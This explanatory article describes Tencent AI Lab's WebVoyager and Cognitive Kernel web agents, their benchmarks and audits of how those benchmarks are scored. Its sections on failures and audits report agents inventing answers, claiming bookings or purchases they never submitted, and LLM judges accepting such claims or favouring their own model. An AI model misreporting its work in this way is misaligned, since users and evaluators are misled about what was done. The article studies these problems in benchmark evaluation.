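# WebVoyager and Cognitive Kernel: Tencent AI Lab's web agents of 2024

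## Web agents and how WebVoyager browses

A web agent is a program in which a language model operates a web browser to complete a task given in words. A user might ask for the cheapest flight on a certain date, or for a salmon recipe that takes under half an hour. The program shows the model the current page, the model outputs an action such as a click, and the program performs it. This cycle repeats until the model returns an answer.

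Before 2024, most research on web agents did not use live websites. Some groups built simulators with simplified sites. WebArena, from 2023, had more realistic sites, which its makers hosted themselves. Mind2Web, from the same year, gathered more than 2,000 tasks on 137 real websites but tested agents on saved copies of the pages. These setups gave researchers control, because every agent got the same pages and the pages did not change between experiments. But Mind2Web compares an agent with one reference path per task, so it counts a sensible detour as an error. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*. On a set of 90 tasks, their agent, SeeAct, completed 3.3% on saved pages, where every step had to match the reference, and 37.8% on the live sites.

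WebVoyager browses live websites. Hongliang He, of Zhejiang University and Westlake University, built it during an internship at Tencent AI Lab, a research arm of the Chinese internet company Tencent. *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) described the agent in January 2024 and was presented that year at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. In September, *Cognitive Kernel* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a broader system from the lab's Seattle office. Four of the paper's six authors had worked on WebVoyager. Tencent disbanded the lab in March 2026 and moved some of its staff to the team behind its Hunyuan language models, according to Caixin's *Tencent Folds AI Lab Into Hunyuan Team in Major AI Overhaul* (2026).

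On the live web, WebVoyager encountered pop-up windows, floating advertisements and pages that changed from day to day. Hongliang He and colleagues accepted these difficulties, reasoning that a useful agent has to cope with them, but excluded sites that require a login or a CAPTCHA.

### What the model receives

One of the paper's example tasks is to find Apple's Smart Folio, a cover for the iPad, and report the closest pickup location to zip code 90038. WebVoyager starts by opening a browser window of 1024 by 768 pixels. A script called GPT-4V-Act then searches the page's code for elements that a user can click or type into, and draws a black box around each one with a number in the top left corner. The script follows fixed rules about element types, so the agent needs no second model to detect buttons in the picture. WebVoyager sends the labeled screenshot to a multimodal model, which takes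 images as well as text. The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with vision.

The numbers let the model identify a button without stating its position in pixels. The idea comes from Set-of-Mark prompting, an earlier technique that overlays marks on the regions of a photograph. Hongliang He and colleagues tried boxes in several colours and found that the agent succeeded more often with plain black ones.

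With each screenshot, WebVoyager's model also receives a short text that gives the type of each numbered element, the words inside it and sometimes a descriptive label from the page's code. It does not receive a text version of the whole page. Other agents of the time relied on one, either the raw HTML or the accessibility tree, a structured text description of a page's elements that browsers produce for screen readers. Such text can be very long. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a page with 423 elements whose HTML came to 186,490 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, while its screenshot took 1,445. An accessibility tree is more compact than HTML, but He and colleagues still considered it wordy enough to interfere with good decisions.

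### The loop

At step $t$ the model receives a context

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t, I)$$

Here $I$ is the user's instruction, each $o_i$ is an observation (the numbered screenshot and its accompanying text) and each $a_i$ is the model's written response. The model produces $a_t$ from $c_t$, the browser carries it out, and the resulting page becomes $o_{t+1}$.

Each $a_t$ has two parts. The model first writes a brief thought in ordinary language about what the page shows and what to do next, and then one action in a fixed format that the program can parse. This order, reasoning before acting, comes from a prompting method called ReAct. Seven actions are available:

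- Click, with the number of an element. If the click downloads a PDF, the program extracts the text and adds it to the next observation.
- Type, with a number and some text. The program empties the text box, enters the text and presses Enter.
- Scroll, up or down, either for the whole window or for one scrollable area within it.
- Wait, for a page that is still loading.
- GoBack, to the previous page.
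- Google, which abandons the current site and starts afresh from the search engine.
- ANSWER, which ends the run and returns a reply to the user.

In the Smart Folio task, $o_1$ shows Apple's site with its links and buttons numbered. From there, the agent has to find the product and then check pickup availability near the zip code, and every click or typed entry uses a step. The run ended with an ANSWER action naming the Apple Tower Theatre, a store in Los Angeles. A task on the mathematics site Wolfram Alpha took only three steps. The agent was asked to shorten the polynomial $x^5-20x^4+163x^3-676x^2+1424x-1209$. It typed the expression into box 8, scrolled down and correctly answered $(x-4)^5+3(x-4)^3+7$.

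A run is limited to 15 steps. If the browser cannot execute an action, the program shows the model an error message and prompts it to try again, and the new attempt also counts towards the limit.

The formula above describes the full history, but the model does not receive all of it. He and colleagues judged that a long series of old pages might confuse the agent, so the program deletes every observation except the three most recent. All thoughts and actions stay. At step 10 the context is therefore

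$$(a_1, \ldots, a_7, o_8, a_8, o_9, a_9, o_{10}, I)$$

The WebVoyager paper calls this context clipping. The agent's only record of the first seven pages is what the model wrote about them at the time.

### What the screenshots added

To test whether screenshots helped, He and colleagues compared three systems on the WebVoyager task set, 643 tasks they had compiled for 15 websites. The systems were WebVoyager itself, a text-only version that received the accessibility tree instead of the screenshot, and GPT-4 (All Tools), a product OpenAI had released in October 2023 that combined image input, web browsing and code analysis in one model. Human judges read each trajectory, the full record of an agent's observations and actions, and marked the task as done or not done. The task success rate is the share of tasks marked as done, regardless of how many steps the agent needed.

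WebVoyager succeeded on 59.1% of the tasks, the text-only version on 40.1% and GPT-4 (All Tools) on 30.8%. The averages conceal very different results from site to site:

| Website | WebVoyager | Text-only version | GPT-4 (All Tools) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flights | 59.5% | 7.1% | 2.4% |
| Coursera | 73.8% | 23.8% | 31.0% |
| Booking | 43.2% | 2.3% | 22.7% |
| Apple | 65.1% | 34.9% | 44.2% |
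| GitHub | 63.4% | 61.0% | 48.8% |
| ESPN | 38.6% | 36.4% | 31.8% |
| Allrecipes | 53.3% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
| All 15 sites | 59.1% | 40.1% | 30.8% |

Each site has between 41 and 46 tasks. On Google Flights, the text-only agent completed 3 and WebVoyager completed 25. WebVoyager completed 122 more tasks overall, and half of that lead came from Google Flights, Coursera and Booking. Flight and hotel searches involve calendars, which are easy to read in a screenshot but long and tangled as an accessibility tree. The paper does not explain the gap on Coursera. On pages that are mostly text, screenshots helped little or not at all, and on Allrecipes WebVoyager completed one task fewer than the text-only agent. He et al. suspected that dense text was hard to read from an image and concluded that a general agent needs both kinds of input.

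The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of seeing the page, because the text-only version ran on GPT-4 and WebVoyager on GPT-4 Turbo with vision. Seeing the page also did not guarantee that the agent could use a calendar. He and colleagues later ran WebVoyager with two other multimodal models and used GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading version of GPT-4, to judge the results. On Google Flights, WebVoyager scored 51.6% with the original model, 28.6% with GPT-4o and 15.1% with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4o tended to leave the form set to a return trip when the task called for a one-way ticket.

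GPT-4 (All Tools) scored low for a different reason. It could also read images, but it relied on pages fetched through Bing and could not search, sort or click on sites such as Amazon and the BBC. This result is evidence that agents do better when they operate websites directly, and has little to do with screenshots.

### SeeAct and the numbered boxes

SeeAct, an agent that Zheng and colleagues built at Ohio State University, appeared in the same month as WebVoyager and also gave screenshots to GPT-4V. At each step, GPT-4V first looks at the page and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button. The program then matches that description to an element on the page, which researchers call grounding. Unlike WebVoyager, SeeAct's best version uses a smaller model, trained for the purpose, to pick out the 50 most likely elements. GPT-4V then chooses among them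 as in a multiple-choice question.

On 50 live tasks from SeeAct's own evaluation, He and colleagues report that WebVoyager completed 15 (30%) and the best SeeAct agent working without human help completed 13 (26%). The difference is too small to rank the two. The 37.8% that Zheng and colleagues report in a March 2024 revision of their paper is not comparable with either figure because it comes from their larger set of 90 tasks.

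The two groups also disagreed about numbered boxes. Zheng and colleagues had tried them and given them up. On saved pages, GPT-4V got between 14% and 24% of steps right with boxes, and between 33% and 42% when it chose from a text list of elements. Zheng's group examined 100 cases in which the model had described the right action but picked the wrong element. In 54 of them it had made up a box or label, and in the other 46 it had found the right element but given it the wrong number.

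Boxes probably served WebVoyager well enough partly because text accompanies its screenshots, so the model can check a number against the words inside the element. Hongliang He and colleagues noticed that this text reduced such errors. The tests also differed. A wrong choice on a saved page counts as a failed step, but on a live site the agent can go back and try again.

### How it failed

He and colleagues sampled 300 tasks and assigned a main cause to each failure by hand. In 44.4% of the failures, the agent got stuck in navigation and usually ran out of steps. In one task, it had to find the main ingredients of a well-reviewed Beef Wellington recipe on Allrecipes, which required scrolling down several times to reach the list. Partway down, it lost track of whether to scroll up or down and never found the list. In other runs, it typed a vague search query and browsed the irrelevant results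 instead of rewording the query.

Clipping made this worse, and He and colleagues name it as a reason why the agent repeated earlier mistakes. Three steps after the agent leaves a screen, its image is gone from the context. The action "scroll down" remains, but unless the accompanying thought noted what was on the screen, the model has no record that it already searched that part of the page. The paper does not report how many of the stuck runs clipping caused, so it is hard to judge whether keeping only three observations helped more than it hurt.

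Misreading the page accounted for 24.8% of failures. One task asked for the lowest one-way fare from JFK to Heathrow on 22 January. The agent clicked on 22 December, then tried to correct the date at step 6, but failed. Numbered boxes work especially poorly on calendars, which are already full of numbers, and the model sometimes mistook a day of the month for a box's label.

The paper classifies a further 21.8% of failures as hallucination, which here covers any answer that looks right but is wrong, not only fabricated content. In one example, a user asked how long a Coursera course on artificial intelligence for healthcare was and how many quizzes it had. The agent replied that Module 1 had three quizzes, without counting those in the other modules. This kind of failure is the most awkward for users because nothing in the reply shows that it is wrong, whereas a run that stops at step 15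 without an answer has plainly failed.

In the remaining 9.0% the model did not follow its prompt. Sometimes it wrote a thought but no action, so the program had nothing to execute. At other times it stopped early, even with steps left. For example, when asked how many teams play in the Scottish Premiership and when Hibernian's latest match had begun, it answered that there were 12 teams and that finding the kick-off time would take further interaction with the website.

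### From closed models to OpenWebVoyager

These experiments used only closed models, which researchers could prompt but not retrain. Hongliang He and colleagues gave two reasons for not using the open multimodal models of early 2024. Most of them, including LLaVA, shrank every image to 224 by 224 or 336 by 336 pixels, which made the small print on web pages illegible. LLaVA could also handle only 4,096 tokens of context, and a 15-step run needed more than 7,000.

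In *OpenWebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (October 2024) returned to the problem with a newer open model, Idefics2, which has 8 billion parameters and accepts images of up to 980 by 980 pixels. They dropped the numbered boxes because open models had serious trouble reading the numbers off a screenshot. The agent instead receives an unmarked screenshot and an accessibility tree in which every element has a number. Its context holds the last three screenshots but only the current tree, which is typically far longer than the 64 tokens Idefics2 uses to encode a screenshot.

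Training began with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger one. WebVoyager, now running on GPT-4o, attempted 1,516 tasks on 48 websites. He and colleagues kept 1,165 trajectories in which it had reached an answer, right or wrong, and trained Idefics2 to maximise

$$\sum_{t}\left[\log \pi_\theta(h_t \mid q, c_t) + \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid q, c_t, h_t)\right]$$

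where $q$ is the task, $c_t$ the clipped context, $h_t$ the thought and $a_t$ the action. In words, the training raises the probability that the small model writes the same thought as GPT-4o at each step and then takes the same action.

The agent then went through three rounds of exploration and feedback. In each round it received 480 new tasks and had up to five tries at each. GPT-4o judged the results, the successful trajectories were added to the original training data, and the model was trained again. The first round yielded 152 usable trajectories and the third yielded 207.

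The gains were modest. On the WebVoyager task set, the success rate rose from 19.9% after imitation to 25.8% after the third round, or from 128 tasks to 166. On 112 Mind2Web tasks from websites used in training, it rose from 6.3% to 19.6%. On 106 tasks from unfamiliar websites, it rose from 6.6% to 10.4%, a difference of four tasks. GPT-4o scored the results and had also served as the teacher model and filtered the training data, so any systematic leniency in its judgments would have affected both the agent's training and its scores.

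The agent also learned to stop sooner over the rounds of practice. Successful runs on familiar sites tended to be short, so short runs filled the training data, and the average finished run on the WebVoyager task set fell from 6.5 steps to 5.5. By the third round the agent gave an answer on 91.5% of its first tries at the practice tasks, but GPT-4o accepted 18.8% of those tries as successful. He and colleagues found that the agent often made up answers that appeared on none of the pages it visited. One task asked for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe that took less than an hour. The agent returned "Classic Chocolate Chip Cookies", with 4.5 stars and a total time of an hour and ten minutes. It had probably mistaken the word "Classic" in the accessibility tree for the name of a recipe.

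## What WebVoyager's success rates measure

WebVoyager's 59.1% success rate depends on which tasks its benchmark includes and how strictly evaluators grade the results. Both matter beyond the original paper because OpenAI, Google and many smaller companies later reported their own agents' scores on the same tasks.

### How the researchers made the tasks

Hongliang He and colleagues first rewrote tasks from Mind2Web for five of the 15 sites: Google Flights, Google Maps, Google Search, Booking and Wolfram Alpha. They gave GPT-4 Turbo samples of these and had it write about 100 new tasks over 20 rounds. The researchers checked each new task by hand, rewrote it where necessary and made sure the website held the answer. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote the rest from this larger pool of examples, and the researchers checked again for repetition and missing answers. They ended up with 643 tasks.

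The researchers also looked for near-duplicate tasks with a model that scores how similar two sentences are. Of the 206,403 pairs of tasks, only 49 scored above 0.8, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. This is good evidence that the wording varies, but it is little help in judging how hard the tasks are.

Most of the tasks have no fixed right answer. WebVoyager gives a complete and reasonably stable list of correct answers for only 22.3% of them, about 143 tasks. For the others it gives a "possible" answer, because the task asks for a summary, has many acceptable answers, or depends on information that keeps changing, such as an airfare. A program therefore cannot mark the set by comparing each reply with an answer key, and someone has to look at what the agent did.

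### The GPT-4V judge

People judged the runs for the main results, but reading hundreds of trajectories is slow, so the WebVoyager paper also tested GPT-4V as an automatic judge. GPT-4V received the task, the agent's final answer and the last $k$ screenshots, and had to explain its reasoning before deciding whether the agent had completed the task.

The judge's prompt has two rules for when the answer and the screenshots differ. If they contradict each other, the screenshots prevail. If the answer contains something the screenshots do not show, the judge should "choose to believe the content". The second rule gives the agent the benefit of the doubt, even though the same prompt tells the judge not to assume anything the screenshots do not show.

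Three people labeled each of 300 runs and then agreed on a final label. GPT-4V matched that label 75.3% of the time when it saw only the last screenshot, 79.7% with two screenshots, 81.3% with three and 85.3% with all of them.

Raw agreement overstates how good a judge is, since two people who marked at random would still agree on many tasks. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

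Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side says "success". With all the screenshots, GPT-4V passed 58.3% of the runs. Suppose people passed about 59%, as they did on the full set. By chance, both would then pass the same run 34% of the time ($0.583 \times 0.59$) and both would fail it 17% of the time ($0.417 \times 0.41$), so $p_e$ is about 0.51. This gives

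$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.853 - 0.51}{1 - 0.51} \approx 0.70$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The three people had also reached about 0.7 among themselves before any discussion, on a version of kappa for more than two raters, and He and colleagues concluded that GPT-4V was on par with them. That conclusion is slightly generous, because the human figure compares individuals with one another, while GPT-4V's compares it with labels that three people had already discussed and corrected. A single person would probably match those labels more closely than GPT-4V, which got 44 of the 300 wrong.

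### Where the judge and people differed

On the full task set, people passed 59.1% of WebVoyager's runs and GPT-4V passed 57.1%. The two figures are close partly because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On Coursera, people passed 73.8% of the runs and GPT-4V passed 57.9%, a difference of about seven tasks out of 42. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, GPT-4V passed 55.8% and people passed 44.2%.

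GPT-4V also marked the text-only version of the agent more leniently than people did. On arXiv, a site for research papers, that version's success rate was 32.6% when people marked the runs and 50.4% when GPT-4V did. The paper's main result is WebVoyager's lead over the text-only version. Across all 15 sites, that lead was 19.0 points when people marked the runs and about a third smaller, 12.8 points, when GPT-4V did.

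He and colleagues also had each of the three models that had run WebVoyager judge all the results:

| Judge | Agent running on GPT-4V | Agent running on Claude 3 Opus | Agent running on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.1% | 52.8% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 55.1% | 61.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-4o | 63.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Each judge gave the highest success rate to the agent that ran on its own model. For GPT-4V and GPT-4o the margin was under two points, which could be noise. Claude 3 Opus scored its own agent 6.5 points above the next best, while the other two judges ranked that agent last. Claude 3 Opus also agreed least with the human labels, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for GPT-4o.

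### Half the tasks with a search engine

By early 2025, several developers were reporting success rates close to 90%. To test how much skill the tasks required, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, built a deliberately simple agent that only searches Google, opens one of the results and looks for the answer there. It solved 51 of 100 tasks sampled from all 15 sites. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about ten points either way, but a large part of the set clearly needs little of the filtering and form-filling that web agents are built for.

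Xue and colleagues then assembled Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on 136 websites. More than half are crowdworker-written tasks taken directly from Mind2Web, and the researchers wrote 75 new ones. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample from this set. It solved nearly half of the easy tasks but only 3% of the hard ones, which take a person at least 11 steps.

They tested six agents on the new tasks, and at least two people marked each run. Operator, the browser agent OpenAI released in January 2025, completed 61.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%. The other four scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. SeeAct, which some of Xue's co-authors had built a year earlier, scored 30.7%, and Browser Use, an open-source agent, scored 30.0%. On WebVoyager's own tasks, OpenAI had reported 87% for Operator, and Zunic, in *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, had reported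 89.1% for Browser Use.

Harder tasks, stricter marking and the test conditions each explain some of the drop. Xue and colleagues told the agents not to use Google Search, because they wanted to measure how well an agent navigates a given website, and they stopped Browser Use after 25 steps. A user who only wants an answer would not mind if it came from Google, so the gap of nearly 60 points for Browser Use should not be read as a measure of how much its developers exaggerated.

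The automatic judge did worse on these tasks than in the original test. WebVoyager's judging method agreed with people 73.9% of the time with GPT-4o as the judge, and 78.7% with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Xue and colleagues found that the agents' final answers often contained made-up claims, which the judge accepted. Operator also often produced more than 100 screenshots in a run, too many for the judge to handle well. A newer model did not help much. In *WebRetriever* (2026), the same method reached 77.1% agreement on another set of tasks with a Claude Sonnet model as the judge.

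Xue's group replaced it with a method called WebJudge, which does not use the agent's final answer. A model lists the task's requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then uses those screenshots and the agent's actions to judge whether the agent succeeded. With o4-mini as the model, WebJudge's verdicts matched human judgments 85.7% of the time.

### The Emergence audit

Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 643 tasks by hand for *Emergence WebVoyager*. Most of them work at Emergence AI, which builds its own web agent, Agent-E. They found that the tasks do not require the agent to stay on the intended website, so an agent that gets stuck on Allrecipes can look for its recipe elsewhere. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. Developers have to replace them with later dates, and a date further in the future can take more clicks to reach in a calendar.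 One task asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now", so the right answer depends on the time of day.

The auditors judged about 15% of the tasks too easy to test a web agent. One task is to find the men's 100-metre world record, which most language models can give without opening a browser.

Developers also ran the set in very different ways. Akkil and colleagues compiled what each had disclosed:

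| Agent | Tasks used | Who judged | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, later version | all 643 | one person per task | 81.2% |
| Browser Use | 588, after removing 55 | a model, with people rechecking failures | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635, after removing 8 | a model | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner (Google DeepMind) | unknown number removed | three people per task | 83.5% |
| Operator | unknown number removed | not disclosed | 87% |

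Browser Use's procedure could only raise its score, because people corrected false failures but did not correct false successes. According to the audit, many of the 55 tasks its developers had removed as "impossible" were difficult but possible. Skyvern rewrote some tasks to make them easier. For example, it changed a search for a five-star chocolate chip cookie recipe to a search for one with at least 4.5 stars. OpenWebVoyager had returned a 4.5-star recipe for the original task.

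Removing tasks can change a score considerably. In *Back to Basics* (2026), one agent scored 60.3% on all 643 tasks and 69.2% on the 536 left after the researchers removed outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete from their network. The agent had passed only 17 of the 107 removed tasks. Removing impossible tasks is reasonable, but researchers still haven't agreed on which ones to remove. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) removes about 48 tasks and changes the dates in about 50 others, while *RMSWeb* (2026) uses 588 tasks and compares its results with scores from a different selection of 595.

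Akkil and colleagues wrote a revised set of 535 tasks that names the required website, recalculates dates for each test and includes written success criteria for human markers. A person may step in to solve a CAPTCHA, but an agent gets no second try after its own mistake. Two people marked each run and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator completed 68.6% of the tasks, with success rates ranging from 35% on Booking to 100% on Apple.

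This is substantially lower than OpenAI's 87%, as the company says, but it does not show that OpenAI's figure was wrong, because the auditors had removed easy tasks, added harder ones and failed any run that finished on another website. They did not run Operator on the original tasks under the new rules, so there is no way to tell how much of the 18-point difference comes from each change. Emergence also competes with OpenAI in this market, and the paper has no score for Agent-E on the revised set. The audit's findings about the tasks are easier to trust, since anyone can check them against the tasks.

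### Marking against known answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Mage-VL-Cowork*, kept all 643 tasks and changed the websites instead. They rebuilt the 15 sites offline, each with its own database, so that they knew the correct result of every task. An agent passes only if it visited the necessary pages, carried out the required operations and either gave the right answer or left the database in the right state. Five models had published scores from the live websites to compare:

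| Model | Reported on live sites | Offline copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fara1.5-4B | 80.8% | 68.0% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | 78.2% | 46.8% |
| MolmoWeb-4B | 75.2% | 42.6% |
| OpenWebRL-4B | 74.1% | 47.1% |
| Fara-7B | 73.5% | 40.4% |

All five models scored lower offline, by between 12.8 and 33.1 points. Their scores spanned almost 28 points offline but about seven live, so the usual live testing had hidden large differences between them.

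The Microsoft team read through the runs to find out why. Some agents answered from a search result or from memory without opening the page that held the evidence. Others typed a query but never set the price or date filter, then returned the first plausible item. Some filled in a form and reported success without submitting it, leaving an empty shopping cart or no booking in the database. The team blames the live judge, which in the version they audited received only the last screenshot and was still instructed to accept claims that the screenshots did not show.

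Part of the drop has other causes. An agent that answers correctly from memory fails offline because it didn't visit the page, although the answer might satisfy a user. The copies also differ from the real websites, and at least some of the live scores come from trimmed task sets. Still, the live judge passed runs that left the cart empty, which is a failure by any standard.

### Scores in 2026

Developers now report almost perfect results on the WebVoyager task set. Steel.dev, a company that sells cloud browsers for AI agents, keeps a list of them. The highest is 99.19%, reported in June 2026 by the developer of browser-control, which completed 610 of 615 tasks with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The developer_had left out 28 of the original 643 tasks. Alumnium follows with 98.5% and Surfer 2, from the French company H, with 97.1%. These differences are too small to rank the agents when each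 developer chooses the tasks and the judge.

WebVoyager can still be used to distinguish between agents with lower scores. With the older Claude Opus 4.8, browser-control completed 556 of the 615 tasks, using 47 edited prompts. TinyFish, another agent developer, published a comparison of four agents on 641 tasks, in which its own agent scored highest at 91.1% and the lowest scored 84.2%. In August 2026, Alibaba reported 80.6% on all 643 tasks for a 27-billion-parameter model. The same family of judges supplied the rewards during the model's training and scored its results, so the model may have learned what those judges accept as well as how to complete tasks. However, Alibaba checked the judges' verdicts on 500 runs against human judgment and found 96.4% agreement.

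Reported scores on Online-Mind2Web have also risen. Müller reports 97% for Browser Use in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, up from 30.0% in Xue's test. OpenAI reports 93% for GPT-5.4. Steel.dev notes that Browser Use built its own judge and OpenAI used a different one, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

The choice of judge can even reverse a ranking. Yutori, which makes an agent called Navigator, tested several systems under the same conditions and had both people and WebJudge mark the runs. Steel.dev lists these results:

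| Agent | Judged by people | Judged by WebJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Claude 4.5 ranked last when people marked the runs and second when WebJudge did. The OSU NLP Group at Ohio State University, which made Online-Mind2Web, keeps separate leaderboards for human and automatic marking. Careerflow's *Submit Your Agent for Evaluation* offers human marking of all 300 runs for $3,500, which is not especially expensive. Until the leading developers submit their agents to the same markers, Online-Mind2Web cannot show which of those agents is best either, and scores above 90% leave little room to distinguish between them.

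Agents have more room to improve on other tests, such as ClawBench, which has 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, appointments and job applications. The top ClawBench score in Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* is 33.3%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the newest models is in the top three, so the top score may be low partly because nobody has submitted them.

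## How Cognitive Kernel works and how it was tested

Cognitive Kernel can browse the web, read files and remember past conversations. WebVoyager can operate a website, but it cannot search a spreadsheet on the user's computer or recall what the user told it last week. Hongming Zhang and colleagues present Cognitive Kernel as a step from copilots to autopilots. A copilot relies on the user to supply information and direct the work, while an autopilot finds the information and finishes the task itself. If the user needs to send an invitation, a copilot might draft a template, whereas an autopilot would write the whole email and send it.

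### The design claim

Zhang and colleagues call most agents environment-centric. Developers prepare an environment for one kind of task, and at each step it gives the model a description of the situation and a fixed list of actions. WebVoyager, for example, always sends the model a screenshot of the current page and accepts seven actions. Zhang and colleagues call their own design model-centric. Its policy model, the language model that chooses the next action, first judges whether it has enough information to act. If not, it starts a separate task to get the missing information from the web, a file or an earlier conversation.

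The paper's formal description distinguishes two states at each step $n$. The needed local state, $s_n^l$, is all the task-specific information the system would ideally have. It includes facts that change, such as a restaurant's opening hours, and private ones, such as the contents of a user's file. The observed local state, $s_n^o$, is the part the system actually has. If the policy model determines that $s_n^o$ is missing too much of $s_n^l$, it opens a perception task, $P^0$. This task has the same parts as the whole system: a needed and an observed state, a set of possible actions, the policy model and the memory. It can therefore open another perception task one level down, $P^1$, which can open $P^2$, and so on.

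The system cannot measure the gap between the two states, because it does not have the missing information. The policy model has to estimate the gap based on its training examples. If it underestimates the gap, it will answer without looking anything up.

### The three kernels

Cognitive Kernel has three parts. In one of them, the reasoning kernel, the policy model writes its plans as Python code. Code can include a fallback in case a step fails, repeat a step until it works, or check several sources at once. The kernel also keeps the variables and functions from earlier steps, so the model can write part of a plan, look at the result and continue without rerunning those steps.

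The perception kernel gathers information by operating a live browser. It reads each page as an accessibility tree, without a screenshot. The full tree of a long page can exceed the model's context limit, so the program includes only the elements visible in the current window and removes redundant ones. To click a button, the program finds it by role and name instead of position, because an open drop-down menu can cover another element at the same coordinates. As in WebVoyager, the program deletes old page observations but keeps the model's earlier thoughts.

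While browsing, the model chooses from six actions: click, type, scroll, go back, restart from the homepage, and stop with a summary. WebVoyager has nearly the same fixed set of actions, so Cognitive Kernel differs from environment-centric agents only outside the browser, where its policy model decides whether to browse at all and can combine the result with files and memories.

The perception kernel can count or extract text in a file, move to a given page, search by meaning, or have the model read and summarise a passage. It handles only files that the user has uploaded, so the user still has to find the right one, as with a copilot.

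The memory kernel stores documents and past conversations. Many systems do this by cutting text into chunks of fixed length and turning each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then retrieve the chunks whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. Cognitive Kernel searches at four levels of detail. Suppose it has stored a document that gives the Yellow River's location, China, and its length, 5,464 km:

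- The whole document has one embedding.
- Each proposition, a sentence that states a single fact, has its own. One states that the river is in China and another gives its length.
- Each proposition also has a key concept and a perspective, meaning the aspect it covers. These are "Yellow River, country" and "Yellow River, length", and each pair has an embedding.
- The concepts mentioned in each proposition, here "Yellow River" and "China", are kept for exact matching.

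When a user asks how long the Yellow River is, the kernel extracts "Yellow River" and "length" from the question. The pair closely matches the entry for the river's length, even if most of the document is about something else. The kernel then ranks each document by its best match at any level. For example, if the document-level search scores document A at 0.8 and B at 0.7, and the proposition-level search scores B at 0.9 and C at 0.6, the final order is B, A, C.

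*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark for the memory of chat assistants that three of Cognitive Kernel's authors helped to write, provides some evidence for this design. In its experiments, adding extracted facts to the index made answers 5.4% more accurate. Storing only the facts and discarding the conversations made answers worse overall, because details were lost. Cognitive Kernel likewise uses propositions to find a document but retrieves the document itself. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test what each of the four levels contributes.

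### One request from start to finish

In one demonstration, a user uploads the research paper *Chain-of-Note* and asks for its core idea. The memory kernel splits the paper into its four levels and stores them. The system then reads the document and answers the question.

Next, the user asks how many citations the paper has. The answer is not in the file and changes over time, so the policy model opens a perception task on the web. The perception kernel sends a description of each page to the reasoning kernel, which returns the next click or typed entry. When the perception task finds the number, it stops and passes a summary back to the original task. The system answers that the paper has 41 citations.

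A second demonstration goes in the opposite direction, from the web to a file. The system searches for recent papers on web agents, downloads the first one and counts how often "HTML" appears in it. It answers five, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed by searching the file themselves. These are chosen examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often such requests succeed, but they do show the system moving between the web and a file without the user telling it which to use.

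### Training the policy model

The policy model is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3, Meta's open model, in sizes of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The training data consists of 83,878 samples, of which 33,882 are for following ordinary instructions and 49,996 are for acting as an agent.

In the first stage, the model learned from public collections of instructions, function calls and agent trajectories, along with a small set of examples people wrote for Cognitive Kernel. This taught it the basic actions, but it remained unreliable on unfamiliar requests.

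For the second stage, Zhang and colleagues put the first model online and recorded what it did. Some requests came from users inside the company and others from public datasets, including the WebVoyager task set and a collection of questions about research papers. The researchers judged the results using feedback from users, error messages and outside models such as GPT-4. They then removed the failures and trained the model on the successful trajectories. OpenWebVoyager, which came out a month later, improved through a similar cycle of attempts and filtering.

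### The three tests

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on web tasks, documents and long-term memory. They compared it with commercial assistants, which they used through their websites, and with a version of Cognitive Kernel that ran on GPT-4o:

| System | Web tasks | Documents | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Kernel | 49.0% | 68.2% | 85.9% |
| Cognitive Kernel with GPT-4o | 39.4% | 37.2% | 59.0% |
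| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 33.7% | 63.1% | 59.3% |
| Coze with GPT-4o | 42.3% | 28.6% | 58.1% |
| Kimi | 25.0% | 70.9% | not tested |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 67.6% | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.7% | 55.4% | not tested |

Coze is a platform for building chatbots, and the researchers equipped it with browsing, document and memory plug-ins. Kimi is an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

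#### Web tasks

The 104 web tasks are the test set of Mind2Web-Live, which Pan, Kong and colleagues introduced in *WebCanvas* (2024). They took tasks from Mind2Web, left out those that depended on dates, and updated the rest for the live web. Cognitive Kernel completed 51 tasks and Coze completed 44, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a set this small.

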